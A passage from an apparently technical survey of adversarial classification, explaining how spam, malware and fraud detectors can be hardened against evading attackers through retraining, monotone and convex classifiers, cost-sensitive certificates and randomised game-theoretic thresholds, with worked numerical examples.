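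Even with both reductions, the program handles only dozens of features. With 100 attackers, 200 attacks and 30 features, it needs 600,000 extra product variables and 2.4 million inequalities to define them. With 2,000 features, a modest vocabulary for a spam filter, it would need 40 million product variables.

### Comparisons with other filters

Li and Vorobeychik tested the method in 2014 on the Enron, Ling-Spam and internet advertisement data. The simulated attackers could test five emails with a cost budget of 5, or ten with a budget of 20. In every case, the mixed-integer filter did much better than an ordinary SVM and both the linear and logistic versions of Brückner and Scheffer's squared l2 game.

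The test favoured the new method because the attackers behaved as that method was designed for, while the squared l2 game was designed for a different kind of sender. The results are good evidence that matching the model to the attacker helps, but they do not establish which model better describes real spammers. A test on later spam, like the one Brückner and Scheffer ran, would have been more neutral.

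In 2018, Li and Vorobeychik added an SVM with an l∞ regulariser, which limits the largest weight. According to the duality argument, this is the right penalty against an attacker with an l1 cost, but the mixed-integer filter still did significantly better. Xu and colleagues' theorem, which justifies the penalty, assumes that all the examples share one budget, whereas each spammer here had a separate one. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports that linear classifiers become much more secure if the defender chooses the regulariser to suit the attack and also weights the two kinds of error unequally.

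With the mixed-integer method, the defender doesn't have to decide in advance how many words the filter should use. The number comes from balancing the benefit of each word against the l1 penalty, which is why the method's filters used more words against attackers with larger query budgets.

### Retraining on the attacker's replies

The other method gives up exact optimisation and can use almost any learning algorithm. Li and colleagues call it RAD, for retraining with adversarial examples:

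1. Train a classifier on the current data.
2. For each original malicious example, compute the attacker's best reply to that classifier.
3. Add every new reply to the data as another malicious example, keeping the originals and all earlier replies.
4. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

If there are finitely many possible inputs, the loop must eventually stop. In the experiments it usually took between 5 and 20 rounds.

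The program computes a reply by minimising f(x') + c(x', x), the score plus the cost, with a search called coordinate greedy. The search repeatedly picks a feature at random and changes it if that lowers the total. When the score is linear and each feature has its own separate cost, the best change to one feature does not depend on the others, so the search finds the best reply once it has tried them all.

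Other classifiers can trap the search. Suppose a filter lowers an email's score by 2 only if it contains both "invoice" and "attached", and each word adds 0.4 to the attacker's cost. Adding either word alone raises the cost without lowering the score, so the search never finds the pair. The remedy is to restart the search from several random points and keep the best result, since a starting point that contains one of the words makes the other worth adding. In tests on several types of classifier, a few restarts made failures rare.

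The stopping rule printed in both papers compares logarithms of the total, but the total is negative for every worthwhile evasion, so its logarithm is undefined. A programmer can instead stop the search when a full pass over the features brings no improvement.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a filter counts suspicious words and blocks every email that has at least t of them. Training chooses the t with the fewest errors, or the lower t if there is a tie. Of ten legitimate emails, five contain no suspicious words, three contain one and two contain two. Four spam emails contain four suspicious words each, and the spammer is willing to delete up to three from each email.

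Training on the original data gives t = 3, with no errors. In the first round, each spammer deletes two words, leaving two, and retraining with these four shortened copies added gives t = 2. In the second round, each spammer deletes three words, leaving one, and retraining with these copies added as well gives t = 1.

| Training data | Errors at t = 3 | Errors at t = 2 | Errors at t = 1 | Choice |
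|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original emails | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| With copies from round 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| With copies from both rounds | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

To evade the final filter, a spammer would have to delete all four words, but can delete at most three. Neither side has a new response, so the loop stops. The filter catches all the spam but blocks five of the ten legitimate emails.

After the spammers respond, there are four errors at t = 3, six at t = 2 and five at t = 1. Retraining has therefore made the filter slightly worse, even by the measure it was meant to improve. In the training data, each spammer counts as missed twice at t = 3, once for each copy, although a spammer who faces that filter sends only one version. Each round of copies gives missed spam more weight relative to blocked legitimate mail.

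### The upper bound

The guarantee for RAD concerns the training loss in the last round. That loss covers all the benign examples, every version of every malicious example, and the regulariser. When the loop stops, the best reply to the final classifier is already among the versions of each malicious example, because otherwise the loop would have added it. Losses are never negative, so removing all the other versions can only lower the total. What remains is exactly the one-sided adversarial risk of the final classifier. Therefore

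training loss in the last round ≥ adversarial risk of the final classifier ≥ lowest possible adversarial risk

In the word-counting example, the three numbers are 5, 5 and 4. Li and colleagues state the result as a bound on the lowest possible risk, but the first inequality is more useful to a defender because it bounds the risk of the classifier they have. It holds even if training did not find the best possible weights, as with a neural network. It does not show how close the classifier is to the best one, and it applies only to the training examples.

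Dividing a total weight of 1 equally among each spammer's versions offsets the growing number of copies, but Li and colleagues warn that it loses the guarantee. In the example, each of a spammer's three versions has a weight of one third after two rounds. The loss at t = 3 is then 8/3, or about 2.7, the lowest of the three, so training returns to t = 3 and the loop stops. This is the better filter, but it makes four errors once the spammers reply, so 2.7 is not an upper limit. Multiplying the reweighted loss by the largest number of versions, here 3, gives a valid but loose limit of 8.

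The defender can also count each malicious example once, using whichever known version has the highest loss. That loss is at least as high as the loss on the best reply, so the proof still holds. In the example, the totals after two rounds become 4, 6 and 5, the same as the actual numbers of errors, and training chooses t = 3. But the learning algorithm has to accept this altered loss, whereas plain RAD can use existing software unchanged.

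The bound also assumes that the attacker's search always finds the best reply. Li and colleagues add a margin to the bound on the number of errors to account for searches that sometimes fail. With 1,000 malicious examples and a search that fails 1% of the time, the margin is about 19 errors at 95% confidence.

### How well retraining works

On Enron emails with 30 word features, Li and colleagues found in 2016 that retrained filters performed almost as well as the mixed-integer method, particularly when the attacker's cost of making changes was not too low, and took far less time to train. They then used 2,000 features, far more than the mixed-integer program could handle. Retrained logistic regression, SVMs and neural networks kept very high accuracy however low the attacker's costs were, while the ordinary versions did much worse against attackers with low costs.

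They also tested whether retraining does harm when nobody attacks. On images of handwritten digits, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and were sometimes better. Digits are an easy case, though, since Li and colleagues note that the two classes seem much easier to separate there than in the Enron data. The Enron results are also somewhat reassuring, because precision, the share of flagged emails that really are spam, stayed very high under attack. In a one-sided model, the attack also doesn't change which legitimate emails the filter blocks.

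High precision on such a collection may not carry over to settings where attacks are rare. If a detector blocks 2% of legitimate payments and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, it blocks about 20 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one it could catch.

Another experiment used a model of human attackers instead of calculated attacks. In an earlier study, people had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past an SVM filter, and the researchers had fitted a model to their behaviour. Li and colleagues used this model as the oracle for retraining, which made the filter significantly harder to evade. The people were much less effective than the calculated attacks, so retraining against an optimal attacker may block more legitimate mail than necessary, though ten emails are too few to estimate how much more.

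### When the attacker searches better than the defender

A detector that has faced only weaker attacks can fail against a stronger one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) examines PAD-SMA, a hardened Android malware detector. Fifteen attacks that follow the slope of the detector's score had succeeded less than 17% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. A new attack designed for yes-or-no features succeeded 36% of the time with fewer than ten changes and 95% of the time with no limit.

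A defender who uses retraining should test the final classifier with a different search from the one that produced the copies. If the new search finds lower-cost evasions, the loop stopped too early, and the defender should add them to the data and continue. The search should also preserve the dependencies between features. *FENCE* (2019), for instance, reports that adding 12 network connections could make a classifier accept malicious traffic while the attack kept working. A standard attack from image recognition ignored these dependencies.

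### Keeping false positives under control

Each round can add one copy of every malicious example, so a training set that starts with 1,000 emails of each class could contain 21,000 malicious examples after 20 rounds, and still only 1,000 benign ones. The defender should set aside a sample of legitimate mail before the first round and measure the share that the filter blocks after every round. This measurement doesn't require simulating an attack, because legitimate mail stays fixed in this model. A steady rise, like the one from none to two to five blocked emails in the word-counting example, is a reason to change the weighting or go back to an earlier filter.

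Computing replies only for cluster centres slows the accumulation of copies. With 100 clusters, 20 rounds add at most 2,000 copies instead of 20,000. Li and colleagues found that this approach shortened training and left accuracy fairly stable. With clustering, the bound applies to the cluster centres, not to each email.

It also helps to count the copies whose features exactly match those of a legitimate email. In the example, all eight match. No choice of weights can separate two emails with identical features, so for each of these copies the filter must either miss the spam or block the legitimate email. If there are many such copies, a feature that still distinguishes them, such as the age of the sender's account, will help the defender more than another round of training.

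Adversarial training code written for images usually alters every example, whatever its class, so the defender should check that training leaves the benign examples unchanged.

A defender with a fixed limit on false positives, such as one legitimate email in 1,000, can raise the threshold after training until the filter meets the limit. This changes the attackers' best replies, because spammers who had given up may now find evasion worthwhile and others can get through with fewer edits. The defender therefore has to recompute the replies before estimating how much spam the filter will miss. If any of the new replies are not in the training data, the old upper bound no longer applies.

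## Guarantees that hold in one direction only

Retraining limits the loss only on the training examples, and only if the simulated attacker searches well. Some classifiers offer a stronger guarantee, a proof that a malicious input stays blocked under any change the attacker is permitted to make. Proving that inputs of every class keep their classification usually sacrifices a lot of accuracy or takes a lot of computing time. A defender who expects only malicious inputs to be modified needs the proof for those inputs alone, and much simpler classifiers can provide it.

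### When adding content cannot help

A malware author can easily add an unused function to a program, but removing one that the program needs may break it. The simplest cost function for this attacker makes additions free and removals impossible:

c(x, x') = 0 if x'ⱼ ≥ xⱼ for every feature j, and infinite otherwise

This is the earlier cost function with separate costs for raising and lowering each feature, where raising always has zero cost and lowering always has infinite cost. Limits on distance are useless against such an attacker, who can add any amount of content.

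A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature rises, so this attacker can do no better than send the original program. The adversarial risk then equals the ordinary loss, so the defender doesn't have to simulate attacks during training.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained and tested a monotonic detector on more than a million Windows programs. They examined which way an attacker could easily change each of its yes-or-no features. Anyone can strip the digital signature from a program, for example, but a malware author will struggle to get one from a trusted company. The detector can therefore safely count a signature as evidence that a program is harmless. They dropped features that attackers can easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept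 8 of 13 feature categories. They also merged two ways of loading the same library function, because an attacker can swap one for the other.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, get the same property by forbidding negative weights. Their linear filter flags an input if

w·x ≥ |b|, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

where b is a negative constant. Words typical of legitimate mail end up with a weight of zero. They still help training to set b, but adding them to a spam email has no effect. In a neural network, the programmer can enforce the rule by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step.

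### The accuracy given up

In work from 2018, Fleshman and colleagues tested two spam filters and two malware detectors, one that read a file's raw bytes and one that looked for particular six-byte sequences. The attacker knew each model completely but could only add content.

| Data | Accuracy without attack, ordinary / non-negative | Malicious items caught without attack, ordinary / non-negative | Successful attacks, ordinary / non-negative |
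|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, raw bytes | 94.1% / 89.4% | 97.2% / 88.8% | 95.4% / 0.6% |
| Malware, byte sequences | 95.5% / 91.1% | 98.7% / 88.5% | 100% / 0% |
| Spam, TREC 2006 | 96.5% / 82.6% | 99.3% / 82.0% | 100% / 0% |
| Spam, TREC 2007 | 99.7% / 93.6% | 99.9% / 94.0% | 100% / 0% |

Seven added words were enough to get every spam email past the ordinary 2006 filter, and four were enough in 2007.

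Fleshman and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy is easy to accept because it consists mostly of missed malware, and false alarms are worse than misses for a security product. This holds for their malware detectors, whose precision hardly changed, but not for the spam filters. If the test emails had the same proportion of spam as the full collections, the published precision and recall imply that the non-negative filters blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007. To avoid this, an email provider would have to raise the threshold and miss still more spam.

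Incer and colleagues report that their detector caught 62% of later malware while flagging 1% of harmless programs. The detection rate was down about 13% from that of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features, a drop they call the cost of security.

### Additions that lower a feature

In theory, the 0.6% of files that evaded the non-negative byte detector should not have been able to. The detector pads every file to a fixed length with a special end-of-file value. Malware in the training data was probably smaller on average than harmless software, so the detector had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Adding a section to a small file replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Fleshman and colleagues suggest giving the padding value no influence on the score.

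The proof must therefore cover the features as well as the classifier. Gimenez and colleagues show that a detector is robust if no permitted edit can lower any feature and the classifier is monotone. Character histograms fail the first condition because adding strings full of other characters lowers a given character's proportion. The standard Windows features include such histograms, so a monotone classifier that uses them has no guarantee of robustness. In tests with these features, a monotone network withstood all the attacks for only 71.5% of malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

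On the 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues chose by hand, no attack evaded either the ordinary network or the monotone one, but the monotonicity constraint reduced the area under the ROC curve from 89.9% to 69.0%. The defender would give up about 21 percentage points for protection against attacks that the eight automated tools had not found.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. For example, the detector's own verdict can serve as a feature. If no permitted edit can turn "malicious" into "benign", then edits cannot lower that feature. So monotonicity does not by itself rule out an accurate detector. The difficulty is finding features that attackers can't lower but that still separate malware from harmless programs.

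Their system ERDALT, with its learned layer L of weighted sums, searches for such features. Training pushes L(δ) to be zero or more for every example δ of a change that an attack makes to the features. Because L is linear, the effects of successive edits add up:

L(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

The score of a monotone classifier on top of this layer then cannot fall, however many known edits the attacker combines. The proof requires the set of possible feature changes to be finite and fully known during training. In practice the examples were incomplete, and the full system resisted the attacks on 96.0% of samples, with an area under the curve of 93.0%.

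### Keeping more of the evidence

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a monotone Android detector that gives up less. An app's features are text strings, such as the permissions it requests. MalSets turns each string into a list of numbers, takes the largest value in each position over all the strings, and combines these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a string can raise a maximum but never lower one. Only the final weights must be non-negative, so the network that processes individual strings can be as flexible as the designer likes.

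The detectors were trained on Google Play apps from 2021, updated every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested from July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives their F-measures without an attack.

| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

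An attacker who knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app evaded the ordinary versions at least 96% of the time, but never evaded a monotone version.

The results are closer if the defender labels attacked apps and retrains on them. When the attacker modified every malicious app and stopped as soon as the detector classified it as benign, the ordinary version of MalSets reached 36.7%, against 38.4% for the monotone one. When the attacker kept going until the app also looked too harmless to be picked for labelling, the ordinary version fell to 30.3%. The monotone version is ahead by 1.7 or 8.1 points under attack and behind by 9.7 points without one. A defender who rarely faces such attacks would probably do better with the ordinary version.

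Monotone detectors also have a limit that more training can't remove. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, the detector must score it at least as high, so the detector can't block the malicious app without blocking the harmless one too. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 strings and 3% with all strings. MalSets can use all of them because a general text model processes strings that never appeared in training.

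### A certified radius from convexity

Monotone classifiers ignore benign evidence and offer no guarantee when an attacker removes content. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) instead certify malicious inputs against any change up to a certain size, whether it adds or removes content, in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*.

In the simplest version, the classifier blocks x if g(x) > 0, where g is a convex function. The graph of a convex function never goes below any of its tangents, so for any change δ

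g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

where ∇g(x) is the list of slopes of g at x, one for each feature. A change of size ‖δ‖ can lower the right-hand side by at most ‖∇g(x)‖\* · ‖δ‖, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. The input therefore stays blocked as long as

‖δ‖ < g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖\*

The right-hand side is the certified radius. For a linear filter, it equals the attacker's minimum evasion cost, because a linear function is its own tangent. For a curved function, it never exceeds the true distance to the boundary but can be shorter.

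For example, with one feature and g(x) = x² − 1, the classifier blocks everything above 1 or below −1. A malicious input at 3 has a score of 8 and a slope of 6. Its certified radius is therefore 8/6, or about 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary is 2.

The same calculation fails for benign inputs. At x = 0.5 the score is −0.75 and the slope is 1, so the tangent reaches zero after a move of 0.75. But the function rises faster than its tangent and reaches zero after a move of only 0.5. A certificate for a benign input requires an upper limit on the score, and the tangent gives only a lower limit. If the score were concave, the tangent would give an upper limit, but malicious inputs would then lose their certificate. Giving each class its own convex score doesn't help either, because the difference between two convex functions is in general neither convex nor concave.

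Convexity also restricts the shape of the benign region, which has to be a convex set. If benign inputs surround the malicious ones, no such set contains the first group and leaves out the second. Pfrommer and colleagues get around this by first transforming the input:

φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|)

where μ is an average taken from the data. They then divide the radius by the largest factor by which φ can stretch a change, which is at most 2 under l1, √2 under l2 and 1 under l∞.

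One way to make a neural network convex is to require non-negative weights after the first layer, except on connections directly from the input. The weights on those connections can have either sign, so benign evidence can lower the score, which it cannot do in a fully non-negative network.

### Radii and running times

In 2023, Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on handwritten 3s and 8s, shirts and T-shirts, cats and dogs, and one family of malware, Allaple.A, whose files they represented as images with one pixel per byte. They compared it with methods that can certify both classes, and set the thresholds so that each classifier was equally accurate on its two classes. Under l1, the new method's radii were similar to or larger than the others' on every data set. On the malware, they were about 100 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies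 of an input and takes the most common answer. Under l2 and l∞, its radii were comparable to the others' but not the largest.

The difference comes from the dual norms. Under l1, the formula divides by the largest single slope, which tends to shrink as an image gains pixels and each pixel matters less. Under l∞, it divides by the sum of all the slopes, which tends to grow as pixels are added.

The next table gives the average time in seconds to certify one input.

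| Method | Digits | Malware | Shirts | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Smoothing with Gaussian noise | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Splitting noise (l1 only) | 0.597 | 994.5 | 0.185 | 0.774 |
| α,β-CROWN, which bounds each layer's output | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |
| Cayley layers (l2 only) | 0.0005 | – | 0.045 | 0.044 |

The convex network needs to calculate the score and its gradient only once each. On the malware data, this was almost 40,000 times faster than Gaussian smoothing. The α,β-CROWN times are for checking a single radius on a smaller network.

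The convex network's weakness is its accuracy on harder data. Without the transformation φ, it reached only 73.4% accuracy on the cat and dog images it was trained on. Pfrommer and colleagues show that some convex network could fit these images perfectly, but leave finding it as an open problem.

An l1 radius of r on the malware images means that changing any r bytes cannot hide the file. Pfrommer and colleagues call this reading illustrative, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes at once. Inserting a single byte near the start does the same, since it shifts all the bytes after it.

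### The same proof with separate prices

The tangent argument does not depend on a symmetric distance. Take the earlier prices pⱼ↑ and pⱼ↓ for raising and lowering feature j, and let g act directly on the features. If ∇ⱼ is the slope for feature j, a malicious input stays blocked against any attacker whose budget is below

g(x) / max over j of { ∇ⱼ / pⱼ↓ , −∇ⱼ / pⱼ↑ }

An attacker can reduce the score by lowering a feature with a positive slope or raising one with a negative slope. If a program scores 6 and its steepest positive slope is 2, on a feature that costs $5 a unit to lower, each dollar spent on that feature reduces the score by at most 2/5. That feature alone therefore limits the certified budget to 6 / (2/5) = $15.

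If additions are free and removals are impossible, the certified budget is unlimited when no slope is negative at the input in question, and zero otherwise. Because only the slopes at that input matter, a convex detector can certify some malicious programs against unlimited additions without being monotone everywhere.

*Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) studies the same one-sided problem for any convex set of changes. Under such a cost function, the changes within an attacker's budget form a convex set, so the paper's approach could in principle handle attacker costs too.

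### A matrix of the defender's harms

With more than two classes, the defender has to decide which mistakes the guarantee should prevent. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) represents this decision as a matrix C. The entry Cⱼₖ is the harm to the defender if an attacker makes the classifier label an input of class j as class k, or zero if the defender doesn't care about that mistake.

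Like other misclassification costs, the matrix C measures the defender's losses and is separate from the attacker's cost function c(x, x'). In Zhang and Evans's experiments, the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε regardless of C. A malware detector needs only one-sided certificates if C assigns 1 to malware accepted as benign and 0 to the reverse error. The 0 means that the defender is indifferent to attacks on benign programs, which may still be possible.

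For each training image, Zhang and Evans calculate Jₖ, a lower limit on how far the score of the true class j stays above the score of class k under any permitted change. If Jₖ is at least zero, no such change can make the classifier prefer class k. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus α times a penalty, averaged within each class:

log(1 + Σₖ Cⱼₖ · exp(−Jₖ))

A larger harm increases the penalty for a small or negative Jₖ, and pairs with zero harm add no penalty. The table compares this with training that protects all pairs equally. The permitted change was 0.2 for the MNIST digits and 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

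| Mistake that matters | Error without attack, equal / cost-sensitive | Relevant images without a certificate, equal / cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 taken for 9 | 3.4% / 3.0% | 10.1% / 1.0% |
| MNIST: 8 taken for any other digit | 3.4% / 3.4% | 22.3% / 5.8% |
| MNIST: even digit taken for any other | 3.4% / 2.8% | 13.1% / 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10: frog taken for bird | 31.8% / 27.9% | 19.9% / 1.2% |
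| CIFAR-10: dog taken for anything else | 31.8% / 30.7% | 57.2% / 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10: vehicle taken for animal | 31.8% / 27.6% | 12.1% / 8.0% |

The gains tend to be largest when few mistakes matter, because the network does not then have to be robust to the rest. Zhang and Evans also tested a case loosely based on cheque forgery, in which the harm from turning a digit into a larger one was the square of the difference. The average certified harm fell from 2.245 to 0.947. They describe both data sets as toys, and their method works only for small networks.

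Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks and to medical images. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and p is the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the correct class, the certified l2 radius is

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. In ordinary smoothing, q is the share of the strongest rival class. Xin and colleagues use the strongest rival among the classes that would cause harm, so their radius is never smaller.

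Suppose a detector labels 60% of the noisy copies of a file as ransomware, 35% as spyware and 5% as harmless, and that σ is 1. The ordinary radius for ransomware is 0.32, because spyware is a close second. If the only harmful mistake is to label ransomware as harmless, the radius is 0.95. The formula doesn't increase the radius for a two-class spam filter, because the only wrong label for spam is already the harmful one. The program has to estimate the label probabilities from a limited number of copies, so each certificate holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

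### When the attacker can remove content

| Guarantee | Changes it covers | Changes outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone classifier | any amount of added content, if additions never lower a feature | removals and substitutions |
| ERDALT | any combination of the feature changes known in training | edits with other effects |
| Feature-convex network | additions and removals within the radius | larger changes, even harmless rewording |
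| Zhang and Evans | changes of up to ε in every feature | a larger change in any one feature |
| Xin and colleagues | changes within the l2 radius, with a chosen confidence | larger changes |

The monotone guarantee does not cover substitution, because a substitution combines a removal with an addition. Replacing "money" with "cash" in the fake lottery email lowered its score even though no word in that example had a negative weight. Merging the two words into one feature restores the guarantee for that swap. The guarantee still leaves a large gap for spam. Fleshman and colleagues value their filter because it forces spammers to rewrite messages instead of just adding words, but this is a weaker deterrent now that rewriting takes little effort.

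Attackers can also pack a program, which compresses or encrypts its contents until it runs. Packing is particularly dangerous for a non-negative classifier, because an input with no visible features always scores below the threshold and counts as benign. An ordinary classifier could learn to treat a program with almost no visible features as suspicious. Incer and colleagues kept signs of packing as a feature because attackers usually have a motive for packing a program.

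Another answer is to run the program and classify what it does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone models to execution logs. Each new line can only raise the estimated probability of malware, so harmless-looking activity cannot cancel a suspicious action already in the log. Malware authors can still write programs that perform fewer suspicious actions or stay inactive while being monitored. Herzog and colleagues' guarantee does not cover removing malicious features, and they describe doing so without breaking the malware as an open problem.

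A guarantee can still be useful against attacks it does not cover. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measures changes on the tree of objects inside a PDF file and trains classifiers with verified robustness to small changes. It reports that these classifiers also raised the cost of evasion for attackers who made other kinds of changes. This extra protection was shown by experiment and not proved, so the defender has to measure it again for each new kind of attack.

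## When the defender should randomise

An attacker who knows a fixed classifier can stop just past the boundary and be sure the disguise will work, because the same input always gets the same verdict. A defender can remove that certainty by choosing at random among several classifiers for each input. Suppose a spammer can evade either of two filters, but no single version of the email evades both. Either filter alone always fails, but an even random choice between them stops half the attacks, as *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) illustrates. Randomising may also lead some spammers to give up. If acceptance is worth $2 and the disguise costs $1.50, the disguise is profitable against a fixed filter, but not if it works only half the time and so earns $1 on average.

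Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that does better. But a stronger attack later broke the defence they built on this result. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two given classifiers helps. Let r₁ and r₂ be their adversarial risks, and s the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same change. An even mix has a risk of

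(r₁ + r₂ − s) / 2

and beats the better classifier only if s is larger than the difference between r₁ and r₂. Otherwise the defender should use the better classifier alone. An uneven mix is never better than both of these options. With risks of 30% and 40%, for example, an s of 20% brings the risk down to 25%, but an s of 5% gives 32.5%, which is worse than the first classifier on its own. Large values of s are rare because a change that fools one classifier often fools others too.

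The proof treats each input separately, so it also holds when only malicious inputs are modified. In that case, benign inputs never count towards s, and the false positive rate of the mix is the average of the two classifiers' rates.

### A game over the attacker's reward

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let the defender use any classifier and derive which ones to randomise between. An input comes from an attacker with probability p. Honest users do not react to the classifier, and their feature vectors v follow a fixed distribution P(v). An attacker chooses v and receives a reward R(v), minus a detection cost c_d if the defender flags v. The model has no separate modification cost, but R(v) can include one. The ideal instance is the vector with the highest reward, and the cost of choosing any other vector is the reward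 the attacker gives up.

The defender's payoff is

−(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · (share of honest users flagged)

where c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. Both players choose at the same time, but the defender's equilibrium strategy is also the one with the best guaranteed payoff, so moving first would not change it.

In most versions of this game, no fixed classifier can be part of an equilibrium. If the defender always flags a certain attack, attackers stop using it, and flagging it then produces only false alarms. If the defender never flags it, attackers switch to it. The defender therefore has to randomise. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender only needs to randomise over thresholds on the attacker's reward, flagging every input whose reward is at least the chosen threshold.

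Their proof starts from the fact that both payoffs depend only on how likely the defender is to flag each vector, not on which classifiers flag it. At equilibrium, this probability never falls as the reward rises, since otherwise attackers could get a higher reward at a lower risk. A random threshold can produce any set of probabilities with this property. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 vectors and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers, but at most 1,025 thresholds to consider. Some equilibria use other classifiers, but they do not give the defender a higher payoff.

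### Solving a case with three attacks

Suppose an app store checks for apps that fake ad clicks. A malicious developer can attack mildly, moderately or aggressively, for a reward of 1, 3 or 6, and keeps the reward even if the store removes the app. Detection costs the developer 10 in future income, and a false alarm costs the store 5. One app in five is malicious. Among honest apps, 70% look like the mild attack, 20% like the moderate one and 10% like the aggressive one.

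The developer will mix all three attacks only if they have the same payoff. If the store flags them with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, this requires

1 − 10π₁ = 3 − 10π₂ = 6 − 10π₃

If the store never flags mild apps, π₂ is 0.2 and π₃ is 0.5, and every attack has a payoff of 1. The store can produce these probabilities by flagging both moderate and aggressive apps with probability 0.2, only aggressive apps with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.5. In general, the store uses each threshold with a probability equal to the increase in reward at that threshold divided by c_d, except at the ends of the range.

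The developer's probabilities must make the store indifferent between flagging and accepting both moderate and aggressive apps. If the developer uses an attack with probability α, the store gains 10α by flagging it and loses 4 × 5 × P(v) in false alarms. This gives α = 0.4 for the moderate attack and 0.2 for the aggressive one, which leaves 0.4 for the mild one. The store would gain 4 and lose 14 by flagging mild apps, so it should never flag them. Where the store randomises, the developer matches the proportions found among honest apps, using the moderate attack twice as often as the aggressive one.

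| Store's rule | Best attack | Attacker's payoff | Honest apps flagged | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | aggressive | 6 | 0% | −6 |
| Flag aggressive apps | moderate | 3 | 10% | −5 |
| Flag moderate and aggressive apps | mild | 1 | 30% | −7 |
| Flag everything | aggressive | −4 | 100% | −16 |
| Random threshold | all equal | 1 | 9% | −2.8 |

The random threshold makes aggressive attacks no more profitable than mild ones. This limits the attacker to the same payoff as flagging all moderate and aggressive apps would, with less than a third of the false alarms. The threshold catches only 18% of malicious apps, so a store that judged it by its detection rate would think it was failing.

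The store's payoff is −2.8 whichever attack the developer chooses. Dritsoula and colleagues use this guarantee to answer the objection that real attackers may not calculate an equilibrium. The store also doesn't need to know the exact cost of a false alarm, because its probabilities are the same for any cost between 2.5 and about 8.3. For costs from there up to 25, it should flag aggressive apps 30% of the time and never flag others, and the attacker's payoff rises to 3.

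The model does not fit ordinary spam filtering, because a spammer earns nothing from an email that the filter blocks. It also assumes that the attacker's penalty for being detected is the same for every attack, whereas a fine for tax evasion grows with the amount hidden.

### When the defender does not know the attacker's payoff

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, remove both restrictions and allow for several types of attacker. A type i attacker gains uᵢ(v) if the defender accepts v and loses dᵢ(v) if the defender flags it. The defender knows how common each type is but not which type sent a given input. For each type, the defender chooses the largest average gain Gᵢ to allow, and flags v with probability

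π(v) = max over i of { 0, (uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)) }

π(v) is the lowest probability of flagging input v that keeps every type within its limit. The defender draws a number t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flags every input v for which π(v) is at least t. The threshold is now on π(v) instead of on the reward, because different types may value the same attack differently. The defender needs only one number per type, and can learn these numbers from labelled examples without estimating how honest users behave.

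This version does cover spam. In the app store example, suppose a developer earned nothing from a flagged app but lost nothing more. The store should then flag aggressive apps half the time and never flag others. Its payoff would be −4, compared with −5 for the best fixed rule, so randomising helps less when detection carries no extra penalty.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 card payments from 2013 and a fraudster who gains the amount of a payment, or nothing if the bank flags it. To hold the average gain to €70, the bank would flag half of all €140 payments and 90% of €700 payments. The trained defender flagged about 90% of €700 payments when a false alarm cost the bank 0.6% of the payment, and about 10% when it cost 7.4%. Since nearly all the payments are legitimate, the stricter policy is tolerable only if flagging leads to something minor, such as a message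 asking the customer to confirm the payment.

### Continuous attacks with an explicit cost

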